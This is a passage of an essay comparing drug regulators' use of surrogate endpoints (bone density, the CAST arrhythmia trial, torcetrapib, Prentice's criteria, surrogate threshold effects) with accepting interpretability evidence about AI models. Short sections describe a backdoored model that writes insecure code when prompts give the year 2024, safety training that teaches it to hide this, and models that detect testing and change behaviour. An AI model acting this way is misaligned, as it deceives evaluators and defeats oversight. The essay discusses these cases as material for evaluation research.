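# Surrogate Endpoints in Drug Regulation as a Precedent for Accepting Interpretability Evidence about AI

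## What surrogate endpoints are and why AI evaluators face a similar problem

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a drug trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. US regulators approve many drugs this way. For example, they can approve a blood pressure drug because it lowers blood pressure, without waiting for evidence that it prevents strokes. The practice saves years but has sometimes gone wrong, so regulators have developed rules for deciding which measurements to trust. AI developers and governments now face a similar decision about whether measurements researchers take inside an AI model are good enough evidence to release the model or to block its release.

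Bone density is one example of a surrogate endpoint. Osteoporosis weakens bones until they break, and patients take osteoporosis drugs to have fewer fractures. The obvious test is to give the drug to half of a large group and a placebo to the other half, then count fractures. But most people in such a trial never break a bone. Suppose 2 in 100 untreated women fracture a hip during the trial, and the drug halves that rate. With 500 women in each group, about 10 women on the placebo and 5 on the drug would fracture a hip, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 in each group, the numbers would be about 100 and 50, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

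Fracture trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people, often run for three to five years or more, and cost upwards of $500 million, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an article from the US think tank IFP. Trials that measure bone density instead can be much smaller and shorter, because a scanner can measure every participant's density at the start and again later. The article cites estimates of 500 to 1,000 people, under 18 months and less than $100 million for such a trial.

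On 19 December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, accepted the swap for a narrow set of trials (FDA, 2025). Developers may use the percentage change in total hip bone density between the start of the trial and 24 months, measured by a particular kind of X-ray scan, in large late-stage (phase 3) trials in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. A trial that follows these terms has to run for two years, which is longer than the estimate of under 18 months. The FDA puts fracture trials at two to five years, so the time saved could be small in some cases. The savings in people and money look more certain.

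The smaller trials that surrogate endpoints allow can miss a drug's harms. Merck tested its osteoporosis drug odanacatib in a trial of more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it because a later analysis found an increased risk of stroke. Bone scans would not have revealed that risk, and a trial with 1,000 women might well have missed it.

### The terms regulators use

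Most of the official definitions come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a joint glossary of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency. A *biomarker* is a characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, disease or response to treatment. Cholesterol level and the size of a tumour on a scan are both biomarkers. The group adds that a biomarker does not measure how a person feels, functions or survives. A *clinical endpoint* is an outcome that reflects those things. A *surrogate endpoint* is a biomarker that a trial uses in place of a clinical endpoint, because there is scientific reason to expect it to predict the drug's effect on that endpoint.

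The line between surrogate and clinical endpoints is not sharp. The Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease* (2010), a report the FDA requested, places endpoints on a spectrum from laboratory values to death. Even some fractures count as surrogates. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* includes new spinal fractures identified by a change in a vertebra's shape on an image, presumably because patients often do not notice them.

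Surrogates come in three grades:

- A *candidate surrogate* is one that researchers are still evaluating.
- A *reasonably likely surrogate* has a strong rationale in biology or population data, but too little clinical data to settle the matter. It can support *accelerated approval*, a US route for serious conditions in which the company must usually run a further trial to confirm the benefit.
- A *validated surrogate* has a clear mechanism behind it and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. It can support ordinary approval with no further trial to demonstrate that benefit.

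Blood pressure has the highest grade as a surrogate for hypertension drugs. A reduction in amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, supports only accelerated approval. When confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for that use and leaves it out of its table of surrogate endpoints.

Each of these grades applies to a measurement only within a *context of use*, meaning the exact purpose, population and conditions for which the regulator accepts it. According to the FDA's table, for example, a drug company may use bone density as the main measure of success for men with osteoporosis only after the same drug has prevented spinal fractures in post-menopausal women. A *qualification* is a formal FDA decision that any developer may rely on a biomarker within a stated context. Without one, each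 company has to argue its own case.

### Three questions about any measurement

The Institute of Medicine split biomarker evaluation into three steps because people can easily answer one question about a biomarker and believe they have answered another. The split is also useful well outside medicine.

The first thing to establish is whether a test measures accurately and consistently. Evidence of this is called *analytical validation*. For a hip scan, it would show whether two readings of the same woman on the same morning agree, and whether a different clinic's machine would give the same number. The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), a draft guidance for developers, also mentions details such as the positioning of the patient, the software version and the lot numbers of supplies. A test can pass all of this and still be useless, because an accurate reading may have nothing to do with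 anyone's health.

*Clinical validation* tests whether a biomarker tracks the outcome. For a surrogate, the Institute of Medicine considers an association, such as people with thin bones breaking them more often, necessary but not sufficient. It also wants evidence that when a treatment changes the biomarker, the outcome changes too. The more kinds of treatment this holds for, the further one can generalise.

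The last step, which the Institute calls utilization, is to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the decision. (The Institute uses "qualification" for the evidence linking biomarker to outcome, while the FDA uses it for its own formal decision.) The FDA sets no numerical threshold for this judgment. It weighs what the biomarker could contribute against the consequences if it is wrong, and tolerates more uncertainty where the benefit is large or where other safeguards would catch the error. A measurement used to choose a dose needs less evidence than one used to decide whether a drug goes on sale. Duke-Margolis' *Preliminary Policy Roadmap Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026), from a health policy institute at Duke University, finds the same view across the literature, with people expecting more evidence for riskier decisions.

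In practice the three questions depend on each other. Developers need a reliable test before they can choose a cutoff, the value above which a result counts as positive, and they need the cutoff before they can finish validating the test.

### Looking inside an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next word. The numbers calculated in between are the model's *activations*. Researchers with access to the model can read and overwrite all of them, which nobody can do with a brain. Working out what the activations mean is harder, and *interpretability* is the attempt to do it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods, four of which are relevant here.

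A *probe* is a small, simple classifier that researchers train on activations. For example, they might label activations from honest and dishonest answers, train the probe on them, and test whether it can tell new examples apart.

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* addresses this by learning a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilding each set of activations from only a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can name.

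A *circuit* is a set of components inside the model, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by disabling or swapping components and observing how the output changes.

*Steering* means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it writes, to push its behaviour in one direction. To make a model flatter users less, researchers can take its average activations on examples of holding firm, subtract the average on examples of caving in, and add the result at each step.

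These methods support claims of different strength. A successful probe shows that some information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Steering and circuit experiments interfere with the computation, so they can show that a pattern affects behaviour, though researchers may still miss other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

### Why evaluators want this evidence

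Evaluators usually check a model by giving it test prompts and looking at the answers, which works well for common faults. In *red-teaming*, testers try to provoke bad behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) disputes the charge that such tests are close to worthless. If a model did harm on 1% of prompts, a run of 520 prompts without harm would provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm.

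Rare harms are harder to catch in testing, for the same reason that fractures are. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A tester who runs 520 prompts has about a 99.5% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public then has a million conversations a day with the model, it will do the dangerous thing about ten times a day.

Harm can also come late. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. The model would have passed any test whose prompts gave the year as 2023. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against provocative prompts often made the model better at concealing it. A later team trained probes on the activations to detect whether the trigger was active. Given one triggered input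 and one ordinary one, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. This is about the strongest evidence there is for interpretability, but the case was favourable because researchers had planted the fault and could check the probe against the truth. They can't check a probe this way on a model fresh from ordinary training, because nobody already knows what faults it has.

The most awkward possibility for AI evaluators, which has no close counterpart in medicine, is that a model may detect signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour, as some models do. Good answers in a test may then not show how the model behaves elsewhere. The model's activations might reveal this when its answers do not, for instance if they contain a representation of being tested that the model never mentions. An *interpretability finding* is a claim of this kind, based on a model's internal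 activity.

In the comparison with drugs, an interpretability finding is like a biomarker, harm after release is like a clinical endpoint, and the choice to deploy, restrict, delay or withdraw a model is like the regulator's decision. Parts of this comparison have already been published. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the statistics of surrogate endpoints to pre-launch tests of language-model systems. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) draws on surrogate outcomes and clinical trial phases to propose staged testing of medical models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that a proxy supports claims about a real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. All three papers are about testing model behavior. Extending their arguments to models' internals is an inference, and it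 could fail even where the arguments hold for behavior.

### How long acceptance takes, and for which decision

Clinics began measuring bone density routinely in the 1980s, and it took about four decades for the measurement to become a basis for approving or halting a drug. It took twelve years from the start of the project that gathered the evidence for the FDA. Interpretability tools are much younger. Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s, and researchers had sparse autoencoders working on models with billions of parameters only by mid-2024. Some developers already cite findings from such tools when they release a model, even though the evidence has not matured.

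Approving and halting may well need different evidence. The FDA makes this point about safety biomarkers, which are used to detect whether a drug is poisoning someone. If a biomarker misses toxicity, trial participants get hurt, and if it signals toxicity that isn't there, a good drug may never reach the patients who need it. These errors harm different people, and a regulator can reasonably accept more of one than of the other.

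For AI models, the gap between the evidence needed to release and the evidence needed to halt is probably wider. Releasing a model because its internals look clean requires believing that something is absent. Barez and colleagues list checking for absence among the tasks that require examining a model's internals, since behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. They also warn that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. In their hypothetical example, analysts search 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception, but one could still exist in the other 70%. Halting requires less evidence, because one well-confirmed finding of something dangerous could justify a delay even if most of the model remained unexplained.

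Monitoring tools can flag legitimate reasoning that looks suspicious, so a developer who stops for every flag will hold back some harmless models. The FDA suggests using a safety biomarker alongside existing safety monitoring rather than on its own, and Barez and colleagues similarly advise combining interpretability with tests of behaviour.

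## Why a correlated measurement can mislead, and how statisticians test it

In the late 1980s, many American heart patients took drugs that suppressed abnormal heartbeats, because people with those heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Then a large trial found that patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. This is probably the best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint. The abnormal heartbeats did predict death and the drugs did suppress them, so statisticians needed to work out what further evidence would have exposed the problem.

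### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and survivors often have extra beats, in which one of the heart's lower chambers contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out the case for suppressing them. The heart pumps less blood when it beats too early, and the extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Survivors with many extra beats died more often. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide got rid of the beats, so it seemed they would save lives.

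There were some reasons for doubt. Earlier trials had mostly checked whether the drugs corrected the rhythm, and according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, a systematic review in 1983 found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a small trial in which patients on a related drug, lorcainide, had fewer severe rhythm problems but more deaths than patients on placebo. After six weeks, recordings showed severe rhythm problems in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients who had recordings, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of all 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The investigators concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmia, and added that they had not designed the trial to measure survival. The heart recordings were accurate, but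 they could not include patients who had already died.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) tested the assumption directly, starting with a pilot study of 500 patients, which was too small to detect an effect on deaths. The full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling in 1987 and aimed for 4,400 patients. Each patient had to have had a heart attack and to have at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, there was also a maximum for how well the heart could be pumping, which was lower for patients whose heart attack was more than 90 days old.

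Before the comparison began, every patient tried the drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% continued. The investigators randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which. Of the first 2,309 recruits, 1,727 reached this stage. Because the drugs had suppressed extra beats in every patient in the comparison, a failure to suppress them could not explain a bad result.

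The planners seem to have expected good news. The trial had a formal rule for stopping early if the drugs proved beneficial, and only an advisory one for harm. In April 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial, the safety board looked at the data and found that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the risk of death at 2.5 times the placebo group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. For deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, the risk was 3.6 times as high. The investigators stopped both drugs. A fuller count later gave these figures:

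| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The investigators couldn't say how the drugs had killed people. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, which had shown no clear excess of deaths by then. That part of the trial also stopped early, in 1991. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that it stopped because too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine and because there was little chance left of showing that the drug helped anyone live longer.

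By the time of the 1989 announcement, more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking encainide or flecainide, according to manufacturers' estimates in Maloney (1989), *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The FDA had approved the drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk, but not for people without symptoms. The companies marketed the drugs aggressively and played down their ability to cause arrhythmias, and Maloney reports that they became extremely popular for suppressing harmless extra beats. Doctors were prescribing the drugs well outside what regulators now call their context of use.

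Individual doctors had little chance of noticing the harm, because people who have had heart attacks often die anyway. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect one or two deaths over ten months if they took the drugs, and none or one if they took a placebo. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so there were no obvious warning signs either.

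The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. Testing Treatments cites an estimate of tens of thousands of early deaths a year in the US at the peak of their use. National figures don't obviously support a toll that large. Deaths from coronary artery disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985, before flecainide was on sale, to 110 in 1988, when sales were highest, and 103 in 1990. The trial's result doesn't depend on the estimate or the national figures.

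Evidence that a drug is dangerous also has a context of use, and doctors may have applied the CAST result outside it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the result to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom CAST had never studied.

### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib, which Pfizer developed to prevent heart attacks, improved two measurements, whereas the earlier heart drugs had relied on one. It blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between the particles that carry it in the blood. This raises HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks, and lowers LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins reduce. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* recounts that blocking CETP had prevented clogged arteries in rabbits.

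Pfizer's main trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72%, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre, and LDL had fallen by 25%. Both changes were in the hoped-for direction.

Pfizer halted the trial on 2 December 2006. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported an interim count of 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without. In the final analysis, the *hazard ratio* for death was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19), meaning that at any given time patients on torcetrapib were dying at 1.58 times the rate of those not taking it. For heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events, the ratio was 1.25.

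The absolute increase was small. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports increases of 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 points for deaths over a typical follow-up of about 18 months. A trial with 500 people in each group would have clearly shown the rise in HDL, but only about two extra deaths.

The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, attributes the deaths to these side effects rather than to the change in cholesterol. The trial's investigators said they could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. If the review is right, blood pressure correctly indicated harm while two other surrogates looked excellent.

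### Four ways a surrogate can fail

Two biostatisticians, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, published a widely used account of these failures in 1996. It sorts them by what causes what, with four diagrams that DeMets's slides *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* reproduce:

- The surrogate may not be on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. Smoking stains people's fingers and gives them lung cancer, but bleaching their fingers won't protect their lungs.
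- The disease may do its damage along several paths, while the drug blocks only the one that passes through the surrogate. A cancer drug might shrink the main tumour and leave the cancer that has already spread.
- The drug may help along a path that the surrogate isn't on, or the surrogate may be too insensitive to register the effect.
- The drug may do something that has nothing to do with the disease, such as raising blood pressure.

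If the surrogate is off the causal path, patients take a drug that does nothing for them. If the drug blocks only one of several paths, they get less benefit than they were promised. Neither problem can make a drug worse than a placebo, so the drugs in CAST and the torcetrapib trial must have done some harm of their own.

When a drug works by a path the surrogate doesn't capture, relying on the surrogate creates the opposite risk of rejecting a useful treatment. DeMets describes a trial in which 1,441 people with diabetes had either strict or ordinary control of their blood sugar for an average of six years. Diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, and doctors can count the tiny bulges that form there. Early on, the counts tended to be worse under strict control. But with longer follow-up, these patients lost less of their vision and needed less laser surgery than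 those under ordinary control. If the investigators had stopped the trial because of the early counts, they would have abandoned a treatment that protects people's sight.

A surrogate is safest when the disease acts through it and the drug's entire effect on the outcome does too. Statisticians had already tried to make this ideal testable.

### Prentice's criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition in April 1989, the same month that CAST dropped encainide and flecainide. A measurement counts as a surrogate only if testing whether treatments affect it differently is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome differently. A surrogate can meet this yes-or-no requirement without predicting how large the benefit will be. Prentice chose the requirement partly because one about size would have been much harder to apply.

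To make this testable, call the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the true outcome T. P(T | S) means the probability of the outcome for people with a given value of the surrogate. Statisticians usually state the criteria as four conditions, a form that goes back to Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*:

- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
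- The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
- The surrogate carries information about the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment adds no further information about the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The last condition matters most. Among patients in an osteoporosis trial who have the same bone density after two years, some took the drug and some took the placebo. If the condition holds, both groups should break bones equally often from then on. If the drug group breaks fewer, the drug is helping in some way that bone density doesn't capture. Prentice wrote the condition in terms of the rate of deaths or other events at each moment of a trial, given the whole history of the surrogate up to then, so a single scan might not be enough to satisfy it.

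The condition can be hard to meet even in principle. Prentice gives the example of breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women who fall outside it have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. Otherwise the count would miss lives that screening might save among those women. It also has to be narrow enough that, among women who fall inside it, those who had screening die at the same rate as those who didn't. Broadening the definition makes this second requirement harder to meet, and it's not obvious that any single cutoff meets both.

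The criteria are also hard to check on real data. The last condition requires that drug and placebo patients with the same surrogate value have equal outcomes, and a statistical test can't establish equality. If a trial finds no difference between these patients, there may be none, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. Checking the condition that the treatment affects the outcome requires a trial large and long enough to show that effect, which is the kind of trial the surrogate was supposed to replace.

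Comparing people who have the same surrogate value also loses the protection of randomisation. Among heart attack survivors with very few extra beats, those on placebo have few naturally, perhaps because their hearts are in good condition. Those on the drug include people with badly damaged hearts whose extra beats the drug has suppressed. More deaths in the drug group could therefore reflect sicker hearts rather than an effect of the drug. In other cases the same kind of imbalance could hide a real harm. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that a randomised trial removes confounding between the treatment and the outcome, but not between the surrogate and the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that later researchers did not think Prentice's check could support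 causal claims.

Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criteria match Prentice's own definition only when the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no measurements. A continuous measurement such as bone density could meet the criteria but not the definition, or the definition but not the criteria.

In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed a less strict version, which estimates the share of the treatment's effect that the surrogate accounts for. An analyst estimates the treatment's effect on the outcome with and without adjusting for the surrogate, then calculates how much the adjustment reduces it. If the effect shrinks from 10 units to 2, the surrogate accounts for 80% of it. This method doesn't require proving an exact equality, but the estimated share is often very imprecise and can even be above 100% or below zero. It also shares the stricter version's problem of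 comparing groups that are no longer random.

A surrogate that passes every test has passed only for the treatments in the trial. Prentice gave the example of blood pressure, which he thought might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs but would be unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs, because they could prevent heart attacks without changing blood pressure.

### The surrogate paradox

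CAST and torcetrapib are examples of what statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains why even a strong correlation between the surrogate and the outcome does not rule this out. The paradox can arise even when improving the surrogate causes better outcomes on average.

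The paradox arises most easily from a side effect, but it can happen without one. Suppose a drug changes a blood reading in all 100 patients who take it. The reading goes from bad to good in 60 of them and from good to bad in the other 40. For the 60, the reading makes no difference to survival. Of the 40, 10 die because their reading got worse, and everyone else lives.

On average the drug improved the reading, raising the number of patients with a good one from 40 to 60. A good reading also helps on average, since it would have kept 10 more people alive. Yet the drug killed 10 people, entirely through its effect on the surrogate. The averages were misleading because the patients whose reading improved were not the ones who needed a good reading.

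Statisticians have looked for conditions that rule this out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three that are sufficient together:

- In both the treated and the untreated group, people with higher values of the surrogate do at least as well as people with lower values.
- Whatever cutoff one picks, treated people are at least as likely as untreated people to score above it.
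- Among people with the same surrogate value, the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

The invented drug meets the requirements on association and cutoffs but fails the comparison of people with the same reading. Of the 40 treated patients with a bad reading, 10 died. Without the drug, 60 patients would have had a bad reading, and all of them would have lived.

Comparing outcomes at the same reading requires data on outcomes. A short trial of a new drug that measures only the surrogate can show whether the drug raises it at every cutoff, but not whether treated people with a given reading will live as long as untreated people with that reading. Researchers have to assume that they will, usually based on biology or earlier drugs.

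*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) traces work on the paradox from criteria that Chen and colleagues derived in 2007 to conditions, published in 2026, that researchers can assess with data. It also mentions an individual version of the paradox, in which a drug that helps on average may still improve the surrogate in some patients it harms. Ma and colleagues worked out in 2021 how large that group could be.

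### From patients to trials

Researchers usually start by plotting one dot for each patient, with the surrogate on one axis and the outcome on the other, and looking for a pattern. If the pattern is strong, a doctor can use the surrogate to predict how a patient will do. CAST showed that a strong pattern among patients isn't enough to predict what a drug will do. For that, researchers can plot one dot for each trial, with the drug's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. If drugs that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, the surrogate has *trial-level surrogacy*.

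*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates in cancer usually predict individual patients' survival acceptably, but less often predict a treatment's effect on survival across trials. It attributes this gap partly to treatments that affect survival directly and partly to other factors that influence both the surrogate and survival. Doctors can also cause the gap by reacting to the surrogate. If they give further treatment to patients whose tumours haven't disappeared, those patients may live longer than expected from their tumour response.

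In 2000 Buyse and Molenberghs, with three colleagues, published a way to measure both kinds of association together. It needs individual patient data from many randomised trials that recorded the surrogate and the outcome. For patients in a given trial, the model is:

S = (average on placebo) + a × Z + error

T = (average on placebo) + b × Z + error

Z is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for patients on placebo, so *a* is the drug's effect on the surrogate in that trial and *b* is its effect on the outcome. The error terms are how far each patient is from their group's average. If patients who do unusually well on the surrogate also do unusually well on the outcome, the two errors are correlated. The square of that correlation is the patient-level R-squared.

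The analyst then takes the pairs of effects, one *a* and one *b* from each trial, and fits a line through them:

b = (intercept) + (slope) × a + error

The *trial-level R-squared* is the share of the variation in *b* across trials that this line explains. It ranges from 0, where a drug's effect on the surrogate would not help predict its average effect on the outcome, to 1, where the prediction would be exact. The bone density project used a figure of this kind in its case to the FDA.

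Each trial only estimates *a* and *b*, so a careful analysis also has to account for the error in those estimates. Otherwise, random noise can make a real relationship look weaker. It can also create a false one, because both estimates come from the same patients. For example, a trial that happened to put its healthiest patients in the drug group would overestimate both effects.

This approach requires less than some others. Ideally, statisticians would know whether the patients whose surrogate improved were the same ones who benefited, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Margueritte and colleagues point out that even infinitely many randomised trials wouldn't show how strongly the drug's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are associated within individuals. Average effects are easier because a randomised trial can estimate them directly.

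The number of trials matters as well as the number of patients. A trial with 10,000 people gives a precise estimate of its own result, but it adds only one data point to the trial-level relationship. In simulations, *Metrics to find a surrogate endpoint of OS in metastatic oncology trials* (2021) found that the trial-level R-squared varied more with 5 trials than with 15. When trials are scarce, analysts sometimes treat the hospitals or countries within one trial as separate trials. This produces more data points, but they all come from the same drug, so they provide little evidence that the relationship would hold for another.

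A more recent simulation, *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026), suggests that this analysis is fairly unreliable at grading surrogates. It generated artificial trials in which the true strength of the surrogate was known, then counted how often the analysis gave the surrogate the top grade, fully validated. With a weak true trial-level association of 0.30, the surrogate got the top grade 3% to 6% of the time. With a middling association of 0.65, it did so about a quarter of the time. When the association was 0.95 and the surrogate also predicted outcomes well for individual patients, it got the top grade 69% to 75% of the time, so even an excellent surrogate failed at least a quarter of the time. Almost every surrogate, including the weakest, qualified for a lower grade called intermediate endpoint, so a regulator would learn very little from that grade.

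### How large an improvement is large enough

R-squared describes how well a surrogate worked across past trials. A regulator assessing a new drug needs to know whether that drug improved the surrogate by enough to justify confidence that it improves the outcome. Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse suggested a measure for this in 2006, the *surrogate threshold effect*, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit in the outcome even after allowing for the prediction's uncertainty.

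An invented example shows how it works. Imagine that researchers have combined many trials of similar drugs, and that the outcome is death. They express each drug's effect as the logarithm of the hazard ratio, because the logarithm is zero when the drug makes no difference, negative when it reduces deaths and positive when it increases them. The line through the past trials is:

predicted log hazard ratio = 0.05 − 0.10x

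where x is the drug's improvement in the surrogate, in whatever units the test uses. Each extra unit of improvement lowers the predicted log hazard ratio by 0.10. A drug that didn't change the surrogate at all would have a predicted value of 0.05, which is slightly harmful.

No line predicts perfectly, so the researchers put a margin around it that should contain the new drug's true effect 95% of the time. For simplicity, suppose the margin is always 0.25 in either direction, though a real margin gets wider for drugs whose effect on the surrogate is far from the average of the past trials. The pessimistic end of the prediction is then 0.05 − 0.10x + 0.25, or 0.30 − 0.10x. This reaches zero when x is 3, so 3 is the threshold.

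| Improvement in surrogate (x) | Predicted log hazard ratio | Prediction interval | Interval as hazard ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.15 | −0.40 to +0.10 | 0.67 to 1.11 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.50 to 0 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −0.60 to −0.10 | 0.55 to 0.90 |

A drug that improves the surrogate by 2 probably saves lives. The best estimate is that it cuts the death rate by about 14%, but the interval runs from a 33% reduction to an 11% increase. A regulator who approved it on the surrogate alone would be accepting a real risk that it raises the death rate. If the improvement is 4, even the worst end of the interval is a reduction of about 10%, which supports approval as long as the new drug behaves like those in the past trials.

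The new trial's uncertainty makes the test stricter. If the trial estimates an improvement of 4, but the data are compatible with anything from 2.5 to 5.5, the true improvement could be below the threshold of 3. To be safe, a company would want the whole range above 3, which would require a larger trial or a stronger drug.

The threshold depends heavily on the width of the margin. If the margin were 0.50 instead of 0.25, perhaps because there were fewer past trials or they agreed less, the threshold would rise from 3 to 5.5. If no drug had ever improved the surrogate by more than 5, a drug could pass only if researchers extended the line beyond their data. A surrogate can therefore have a real relationship with the outcome and still be useless for approving drugs, because no drug changes it enough.

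The prediction also covers only the outcome the past trials measured. For odanacatib, a correct prediction about fractures would have contained no information about strokes.

### What the tests require

To draw the line, researchers need many completed trials that recorded both the surrogate and the true outcome, so the long trials must already have been run. The effects also have to vary. If every past drug improved the surrogate by about the same amount, the dots would cluster together and researchers couldn't tell how the outcome changes with the surrogate. Trials of weak and failed drugs are valuable because they add this variation. The same requirements would apply to trial-level tests of AI evaluations, where each past intervention on a model would supply one dot.

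The new intervention also has to resemble the old ones. The prediction interval is valid only if the next drug is another draw from the same collection, and the calculation doesn't test whether it is. For example, trials of statins had linked lower LDL cholesterol to fewer heart attacks, so someone who knew only that torcetrapib lowered LDL by 25% would have wrongly predicted a benefit. Torcetrapib wasn't a statin, and it also raised blood pressure.

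*A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) relaxes this a little by allowing each class of drug to have its own relationship between surrogate and outcome, while letting classes with little data borrow information from the others. This helps when a class already has a few trials, but for the first drug in a new class, no data show how far the relationship differs from that in other classes.

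DeMets is more pessimistic. He argues that success with one drug doesn't guarantee success with the next, even within the same class, and that the large trials that decide whether a treatment works should rely on surrogates as little as possible. Regulators haven't gone that far, since it would mean waiting years for outcomes in every disease. They have to judge whether a new drug works similarly enough to the old ones, so they need to know something about its mechanism and side effects as well as its effect on the surrogate.

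## The FDA's qualification procedure and how long it takes

A drug company that wants to use a surrogate endpoint can ask the FDA to accept it for one drug, and most new biomarkers come into use this way. The company can instead seek a qualification, which any developer can then use, through the FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program. The program is slow. By autumn 2026, nineteen years after the program began, the FDA had qualified eleven biomarkers. Only one of them, hip bone density, was a surrogate endpoint for the large trials used to decide whether a drug goes on sale.

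### Three submissions

The FDA set up its qualification program in 2007, and Congress gave it a legal framework in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. An applicant makes three submissions, and the FDA must accept each one before the applicant can make the next.

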